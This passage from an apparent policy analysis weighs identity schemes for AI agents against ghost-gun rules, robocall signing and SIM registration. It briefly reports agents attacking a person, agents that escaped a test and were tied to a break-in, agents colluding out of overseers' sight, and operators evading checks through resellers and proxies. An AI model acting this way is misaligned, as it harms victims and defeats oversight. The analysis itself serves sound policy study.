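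The ruling left the rule in force for other sellers, but the rule may change. AmmoLand's *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026) reports that the Justice Department was planning to rewrite it.

### What police recovered before and after

The California figures below come from the state's justice department, as listed in Campus Safety Magazine's *What Are Ghost Guns and Are They Being Used in School Shootings?*. The national figures come from ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*. ATF's totals include conversion devices, which make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, and the last column shows the totals without them.

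| Year | California | United States | United States without conversion devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,572 | 5,926 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 5,490 | 8,504 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 10,877 | 19,273 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 10,098 | 27,232 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 8,340 | 27,490 | 21,674 |

The national total grew by 41% in 2022 and 1% in 2023. Excluding conversion devices, the total fell by 11% in 2023. A separate ATF breakdown by type of weapon lists fewer of these devices, so the real fall may have been smaller. The devices can badly distort local figures. North Dakota reported 17 home-built weapons in the five years to 2021 and 998 in the next two years, but ATF counted 980 conversion devices there between 2019 and 2023.

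California's decline is more convincing because recoveries of ghost guns dropped by 23% between 2021 and 2023, while recoveries of guns with serial numbers dropped by only 1.7%. Police weren't simply finding fewer guns of every kind. The largest quarterly drop came at the end of 2022, soon after the federal rule took effect. But California had introduced its own restrictions in mid-2022, and state and local governments were suing kit companies. The yearly figures can't show how much each of these contributed to the decline.

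Results elsewhere varied. The Trace collected police figures showing that Baltimore's recoveries fell from 516 in 2022 to 347 in 2023, and Philadelphia's from 575 to 526. New York City's fell from 436 to 400, but the city had already recovered 382 by about November 2024, so its 2024 total may well have exceeded 2023's. San Diego County recovered 207 in 2022, 210 in 2023 and 129 in 2024, according to Times of San Diego (2025).

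Recovery counts cover only the guns that police found and reported, so they depend partly on what police were looking for. ATF thinks part of the national rise came from officers learning to recognise and report home-built guns. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* had to estimate the number of home-built guns from records of guns whose manufacturer was unknown, and suggests that some of the state's earlier rise may reflect enforcement of a 2019 registration law.

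Counts of recovered guns also lag behind changes in sales. For guns that ATF could trace, the median time between sale and recovery was 2.9 years in 2023. If kit guns take about as long to turn up, many of those recovered in 2023 were sold before the rule, and its full effect would appear later.

A fall in ghost-gun recoveries doesn't show that fewer people were shot, since a criminal who can't get a kit may get an ordinary gun. California's gun homicide rate did fall by 35% in three years, to a record low in 2024. *A Strategic Plan to Sustain California’s Record Progress Against Gun Violence* (California Office of Gun Violence Prevention, 2026) credits the ghost-gun laws and several other measures, including programmes that try to stop retaliatory shootings.

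A December 2024 survey of gun owners may be the closest thing to a direct test of the federal rule. Fletcher, Azrael and Miller (2026), in *Privately made firearm in the US*, estimate that 2.9 million American adults own about 10.1 million home-built guns, roughly half of which have no serial number. Among owners who had acquired one in the previous two years, 67% had undergone a background check for it, compared with 45% of those whose latest acquisition was older. The shares whose gun had a serial number were 69% and 54%, a difference that could be due to chance.

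Both differences are in the direction the rule's supporters would expect. However, only 138 people in the survey owned a home-built gun, which Fletcher and colleagues say was too few to measure the rule's effect. People who bought a gun for a crime may also be unlikely to mention it in a survey.

### Why a rule on sellers could work

ATF could enforce the federal rule without finding home workshops, because the rule applied to companies that advertised to the public, took payments and shipped parcels. One of them, Polymer80, made more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns that police recovered at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021. By 2024 it had effectively shut down, after lawsuits and the loss of much of its market. Recoveries of its guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024, according to Everytown, a gun-control group.

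From 2018, California also required people who made a gun at home to apply to the state for a serial number, and most people who already had an unnumbered gun had until January 2019 to do the same. By the end of 2023, the state had received applications for 7,784 guns, while police had recovered 37,064 without numbers. These figures suggest that most people whose guns ended up with the police hadn't applied, but the overall compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many unnumbered guns were in the state.

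David Pucino, a lawyer at the gun-control group Giffords, told The Trace that the drop in kit sales suggests many buyers had wanted to avoid gun laws, often because they were traffickers. He reasons that hobbyists who enjoyed finishing a gun could have kept buying kits with serial numbers. That is plausible, but some law-abiding customers may also have stopped buying because they disliked the paperwork or didn't want their names in a record.

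The rule had less effect on people who make guns without a kit. A retired ATF agent told The Trace that it had clearly affected some kinds of ghost gun but not others, and Everytown reports that police are finding more 3D-printed ones. California has responded by extending its laws to some of the machines and digital files used to make them. Kits already in circulation also remain a problem. In 2023, California police still recovered about five times as many ghost guns as in 2019.

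### Who would the kit seller be for agents?

The closest match would be a company that sold computers with a framework and an open-weight model already installed. A government could require the company to give each machine an identifier and record who bought it. This would cover customers who wanted an agent but didn't want to set one up. Customers who objected could install OpenClaw themselves for free, with instructions from a chatbot if they needed them.

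Kit buyers had a harder time replacing what they lost, because most of them couldn't easily make the part that the kit supplied. The framework is easier to replace, and so is a model that anyone can download from a distribution site. An operator is more likely to have trouble getting a household network address, a verified phone number or an account with the vendor of a leading model. Some businesses, including the resellers of Claude accounts and the proxy companies that accept a throwaway email address, already sell these to people who want to avoid checks. These businesses resemble Polymer80 more closely than OpenClaw's volunteers do, since avoiding a check is much of what their customers pay for.

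These markets are much less concentrated than the one for gun kits. Claude has many unofficial resellers, and NetNut's customers could switch to other proxy companies after it was taken down. Closing the largest seller would therefore probably achieve less than closing Polymer80 did. A large vendor such as Anthropic could still hinder all its resellers at once by getting better at detecting shared accounts.

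### Where the comparison fails

A kit company has to make and ship 200,000 kits to supply 200,000 people, whereas an AI developer can publish one file, and anyone who downloads it can pass on perfect copies. Files for printed guns spread in much the same way, although making each gun still requires a printer and materials.

Software also crosses borders without passing through customs. A country can inspect gun kits shipped from abroad, but an American operator may download a Chinese open-weight model from a server in any country, or get it on a memory stick.

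A gun leaves physical evidence even without a serial number. Police can count the ghost guns they seize, and marks on cartridge cases can link two shootings to the same gun. An agent may leave messages and network records, but a victim can't always tell that an agent was involved, let alone whether it ran on a private machine. No equivalent of the California series exists for unidentified agents, so a government that regulated their suppliers would struggle to tell whether the policy worked.

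The gun rule also combined background checks, which stop some people from buying, with serial numbers, which help police trace a gun afterwards. We can't tell from the fall in recoveries which mattered more. Only the serial number has an obvious counterpart for agents. Federal law bars some people, such as those with felony convictions, from having guns, but there is no similar list of people who may not run an agent. If the background checks caused most of the fall, an identifier alone would have a smaller effect.

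Agents have far more ordinary uses than guns, from sorting email to comparing flights, so a rule on their suppliers would affect many more people who pose no danger. Most home-built guns don't turn up in police records either. ATF counted 92,702 from 2017 to 2023, equal to less than 1% of the estimated 10.1 million in private hands. But a serial number reveals little about a gun owner, since it stays on the gun and usually matters only if police recover it. An agent's identifier could reveal much more about its owner's life unless the owner's name stayed sealed.

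Agents are easier to control than home-built guns in one respect. A finished gun works without anyone else's cooperation, so the law has to act mainly when somebody buys the gun or its parts. An agent that deals with other people usually needs a service to accept each action it takes. GitHub, for example, could have asked MJ Rathbun for an identifier at every visit, even though it had no part in building the agent.

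## Does a partial scheme reduce harm when the worst operators stay out?

If GitHub asked every agent for an identifier, most of the agents that supplied one would probably belong to people with nothing to hide. The responses would help GitHub decide which agents to examine more closely. Any reduction in harm would depend on what GitHub did about the agents that didn't supply one, and on where their operators went next.

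### How well identifiers sort agents

Suppose 1,000 agents use a service and 50 of them are harmful. Five of these obtain identifiers, perhaps through borrowed or stolen accounts, and the other 45 do not. The table shows what the service would find if most of the 950 harmless agents identified themselves, and if few did.

| Harmless agents with an identifier | Harmful share of identified agents | Harmful share of unidentified agents |
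|---|---|---|
| 900 of 950 | 5 of 905 (0.6%) | 45 of 95 (47%) |
| 200 of 950 | 5 of 205 (2.4%) | 45 of 795 (under 6%) |

With high uptake, nearly half the unidentified agents are harmful, so the service has good reason to look closely at all of them. With low uptake, the share is barely above the 5% for all agents, so a missing identifier is very weak evidence that an agent is harmful. The harmful operators behave the same way in both cases. Refusing every unidentified agent would keep out the same 45 harmful ones, but it would also turn away 50 harmless agents with high uptake and 750 with low uptake.

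The unidentified group is worse than average only if harmless agents are more likely than harmful ones to have an identifier. In the low-uptake case, 21% of harmless agents and 10% of harmful ones have one. If 21% of harmful agents had one too, the identified and unidentified groups would contain the same share of harmful agents. If more than 21% did, having an identifier would be a mild warning sign.

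### From sorting to preventing harm

Sorting agents prevents nothing until a service acts on the result, and an operator whom one service refuses may find another. A rough estimate of the share of harm prevented multiplies three numbers:

- the share of harm that must pass through a service that checks identifiers
- the share of harmful operators whom the check stops
- the share of those operators who don't switch to another route

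Suppose agents would otherwise steal $100 million in a year, and 60% of the thefts need a bank or telephone company that checks identity. The check stops half of the operators, and 70% of those give up. The scheme then prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21% of the harm, or $21 million. These figures are invented, but they show that the total reduction can be modest even when each percentage is fairly high. Even if the check stopped 90% of the operators, the scheme would prevent only 38% of the harm.

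The real numbers will vary by type of harm. People can post insults on almost any website, so very few insults have to pass a check. A fraudster who expects to steal thousands won't be put off by paying $25 for a stolen profile. Switching networks can also be easy, since most of NetNut's addresses soon turned up on other proxy networks.

The estimate also assumes that the operators who are stopped cause as much harm as the rest. If they are mostly amateurs responsible for a fifth of the harm, the result is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7, or about 8%. Skilled operators are probably both more harmful and harder to stop, so the simple estimate is likely too optimistic.

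### Does harm fall as registration rises?

*Law at the Speed of AI* gives a central role to the share of agents with identifiers, which that calculation leaves out. The paper proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would check a registered agent's actions against written limits before they took effect. It concludes that AULA would reduce harm across an economy more as the proportion of registered participants rose, because it mostly affects registered agents. A footnote adds that organisations could also reduce harm from unregistered agents by refusing to deal with them.

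This depends on several assumptions:

- The agents that join would otherwise have caused some harm. The most careful operators may well join first, in which case early registrations would achieve the least.
- The written limits are good ones. The paper acknowledges that poor drafting can cause more harm than it prevents.
- Services can recognise unregistered agents and will turn them away. The paper reports that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorised. An agent that logs in as the customer may still get through.

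In the example of 1,000 agents, if the number of honest agents that register rises from 200 to 900, the registered share rises from about 21% to 91%, but the same 45 harmful agents stay outside. They do less harm only if services respond to the higher registration by refusing unregistered agents. Harm from determined operators might therefore stay level for a long time and then drop when a few large services start refusing them.

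According to the paper, someone with means and motive can still operate outside AULA, although at a higher cost. If an operator moves a software agent to a machine without the necessary controls, nothing technical ties the agent to its registration. The paper has no figures yet, but a supercomputer simulation is comparing the harm that agents cause under AULA and under existing controls, at different levels of registration. Its results will be more useful if the simulated offenders can buy identifiers and change services, as real offenders would.

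### What happened when phone companies began signing calls

American phone companies have run a partial identity scheme called STIR/SHAKEN for more than five years. It deals with spoofing, in which a caller makes a false number appear on the recipient's phone. Scammers often spoof numbers when making robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began requiring the scheme on 30 June 2021.

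The company that puts a call onto the network signs it digitally and gives it a rating. An A means the company can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A B means it can identify the customer but hasn't verified that link. A C covers calls for which it can do neither, such as those from abroad. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. As *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) points out, the signature authenticates the company that signed the call, not the caller, so the rating is only as reliable as that company.

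Phone companies' use of call signatures is still uneven. According to TransNexus's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from phone companies that buy its software, 54.8% of calls arrived signed that month, the highest share it has recorded. TNS, another supplier, found that the largest US carriers signed 85% of the traffic between them in 2025, compared with 17.5% for smaller carriers. A call can also lose its signature on the way, because the scheme works only on internet-based networks and some calls still cross older equipment (*Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025)), so an honest caller can look like one who never took part.

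Many unwanted calls have valid signatures. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules proposed in May, cites an estimate that 48% of illegal calls have an A-level attestation. The estimate comes from Numeracle, a company that verifies callers. The proposal also cites an American Bankers Association study of 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B. In 2024, one phone company gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that imitated President Biden's voice.

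Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves at North Carolina State University measured unsolicited calls with honeypots, which are phone numbers that nobody uses. Commsrisk's *Academics Find Reduction in US Robocalls but Spammers Have Adapted to STIR/SHAKEN* reports the results. Some unsolicited calls are legal, so the honeypot figure in the table doesn't measure crime.

| Calls counted | Share with an A |
|---|---|
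| All calls received by TransNexus's customers, August 2026 | 33.8% |
| Unsolicited calls to a honeypot that began in 2024 | 44.3% |
| Illegal calls, as estimated by Numeracle | 48% |
| Signed calls from the ten providers with the highest robocall rates, August 2026 | 71% |

These figures come from different samples. If they all described the same traffic, an A would make a call slightly more suspicious, but in TransNexus's own data A-rated calls were less likely to be robocalls. Robocalls made up 1.6% of A-rated calls, 3.2% of all calls and 7.8% of C-rated calls. The ratings therefore seem to be somewhat informative, though much less than the scheme's designers presumably hoped.

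### Did signing reduce unwanted calls?

Monthly scam robocalls fell from 2.1 billion to 1.1 billion in the year after the requirement took effect, according to the consumer group CALPIRG. Prasad and colleagues also found a long-term decline of between 25% and 50%, but could not attribute it to any single cause. Phone companies were blocking more calls and regulators were pursuing offenders during the same period.

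Complaints offer a slightly better test, because signing should affect spoofing more than other nuisance calls. Figures in the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) show that complaints about false caller ID fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, from 57,075 to 29,180, while complaints about sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list fell by only 25%. The difference is consistent with signing having made spoofing harder, but people may instead have become less likely to notice or report it.

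The improvement in scam calls didn't last. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues report in *Robocalls* (2026) that US robocalls averaged 2.56 billion a month in 2025, the highest in six years. That count appears to cover scam and telemarketing calls, which rose by 15.6% that year. Total robocalls, which include appointment reminders and other wanted calls, rose by just under 2% in the first ten months of the year, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that the scheme has been ineffective because it can't fully authenticate calls from abroad or calls that cross old equipment, and because robocallers have adapted. That may be too harsh, since nobody knows how many calls there would have been without the scheme.

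Signatures can also help investigators trace calls back to the company that let them onto the network. Prasad and colleagues found that about 99% of the robocall campaigns targeted in one enforcement project stopped afterwards. But those campaigns accounted for only 5.5% of the robocalls in the study, and on average the investigation came 387 days after the first call.

Regulators may find it easier to police the offenders' phone companies than the offenders themselves. One analysis cited by the FCC traced 80% of illegal calls to 25 carriers, out of more than 10,000 providers in the FCC's database. Some of these companies have little reason to be strict because they earn money from every call. The FCC has proposed making each phone company investigate the companies that send it calls, including their owners and any former names. An identity scheme for agents would need similar supervision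 of its issuers.

### Compulsory registration of SIM cards

Around 90 countries required people to show identification before using a prepaid SIM card, according to GSMA's *Mandatory ‘real name’ registration by prepaid SIM card users*. GSMA represents mobile phone operators, which have to register the customers. An unregistered card may not work at all, so registration among honest customers can be much higher than in a voluntary scheme.

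The effect on crime is harder to find. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) said there was no empirical evidence that registration directly reduced crime. Mexico introduced compulsory registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the associated crimes (Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*). Neither source is neutral, since GSMA's members would save money if governments dropped these rules and Statewatch campaigns for civil liberties. But the law journal article *Missed Connections* also found that governments had offered little more than anecdotes as evidence, and that some case studies pointed to the opposite effect.

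The Philippines adopted a registration law in 2022, when it had about 120 million mobile users, 95% of them on prepaid cards, according to Inquirer's *PNP*. Altwlkany and colleagues cite a report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN that scam texts fell in 2025 but scam calls rose by 78% in the third quarter. Scammers may have switched from texts to calls, but other changes could explain the pattern. The figures also come several years after the law passed, so they are weak evidence either way.

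Criminals can get around SIM registration by having somebody else buy the card. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* warns of an underground market in stolen and fraudulently registered cards, and of refugees and poor people losing access because they lack documents. It is unclear what share of SIM cards used for crime are registered, so the comparison with signed calls can't go further.

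Agent identifiers could follow the same course. In the example of 1,000 agents, only five harmful ones got identifiers, but that number would probably rise if services began to refuse agents without them. Suppose 900 harmless agents have identifiers and 30 of the 45 excluded operators buy one. The check would still stop the other 15, but 35 of the 935 identified agents would be harmful. That is 3.7%, which isn't far below the original 5%.

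### Accidents by people who mean well

A partial scheme should help most with operators who intend no harm, because they have no reason to buy a false identity or move to another service. If one of their agents goes wrong, someone can tell the operator, who will usually want to stop it.

Suppose 80% of well-meaning operators have identifiers, half the damage from a typical accident happens after someone could have contacted the operator, and 90% of operators respond in time. The scheme then prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of the harm from accidents. If only 20% of the operators have identifiers, it prevents 9%. In this case the benefit rises in proportion to the share of operators registered, as *Law at the Speed of AI* claims. The benefit is smaller when an agent does all its damage at once, for example by sending one large payment to the wrong person, though an identifier would still help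 the victim ask for the money back.

Identifiers could also help people who haven't had an accident yet. Chan and colleagues suggest linking them to information about other copies of the same system, much as serial numbers let a manufacturer recall a faulty product. If one version of a framework started paying every bill twice, its developers could warn the registered operators using it. An identifier could also link an agent to any others it had started, so an operator could find and stop them all.

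A missing identifier can delay attribution even when the operator isn't hiding. It took nine days to connect OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. An identifier in the traffic might have reduced that to hours, although agents that had escaped from a test might not have carried one. California has since sued OpenAI over this and other alleged attacks, so the eventual identification had legal consequences.

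Being able to contact an agent's operator isn't enough to deal with some accidents. Reid and colleagues find that things can go wrong even among people who keep to agreed rules. For example, agents may communicate in ways that people can't follow, or generate more decisions than their supervisors can review. An identifier shows whose agents are involved but doesn't make their messages clearer. *Law at the Speed of AI* therefore says that AULA would not necessarily prevent miscommunication and collusion between registered agents, but would limit the consequences and attribute them to someone.

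The line between careless and malicious operators is often blurred. If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, the attack on Shambaugh began as an accident, and a quick message to the operator might have ended it that day. But the operator had already taken care to stay hidden. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the harm agents cause is accidental.

### When an identifier makes people less careful

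A service that checks identifiers may start to treat identified agents as safe. Suppose each of the 50 harmful agents would have stolen $1,000, for a total of $50,000. Refusing the 45 without identifiers cuts the loss to $5,000. But if the service then raises the spending limit for identified agents, and the remaining five steal $10,000 each, the total loss is $50,000 again.

Phone companies already have a version of this problem. The FCC says that wrong ratings may lend "false legitimacy" to bad actors, and TNS's 2026 report finds that an A rating gives less assurance that a call is legitimate. Phone companies also use the ratings to decide which calls to block or label as spam, so a wrong A rating can help a scam call get through when it would otherwise have been blocked.

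A low rating can mislead people too. Convo, which relays video calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might receive a C rating and that phone companies might then block them as spam. Harmless agents would face a similar risk if their operators couldn't get a good identifier.

The FCC has proposed that phone companies show people an A rating only if they also show the caller's verified identity. Services could likewise state who an agent's operator is and what the issuer checked, instead of displaying a tick. They could also keep the same spending caps and confirmations for identified agents until those agents had a good record, and use the identifier mainly to find the operator if something went wrong.
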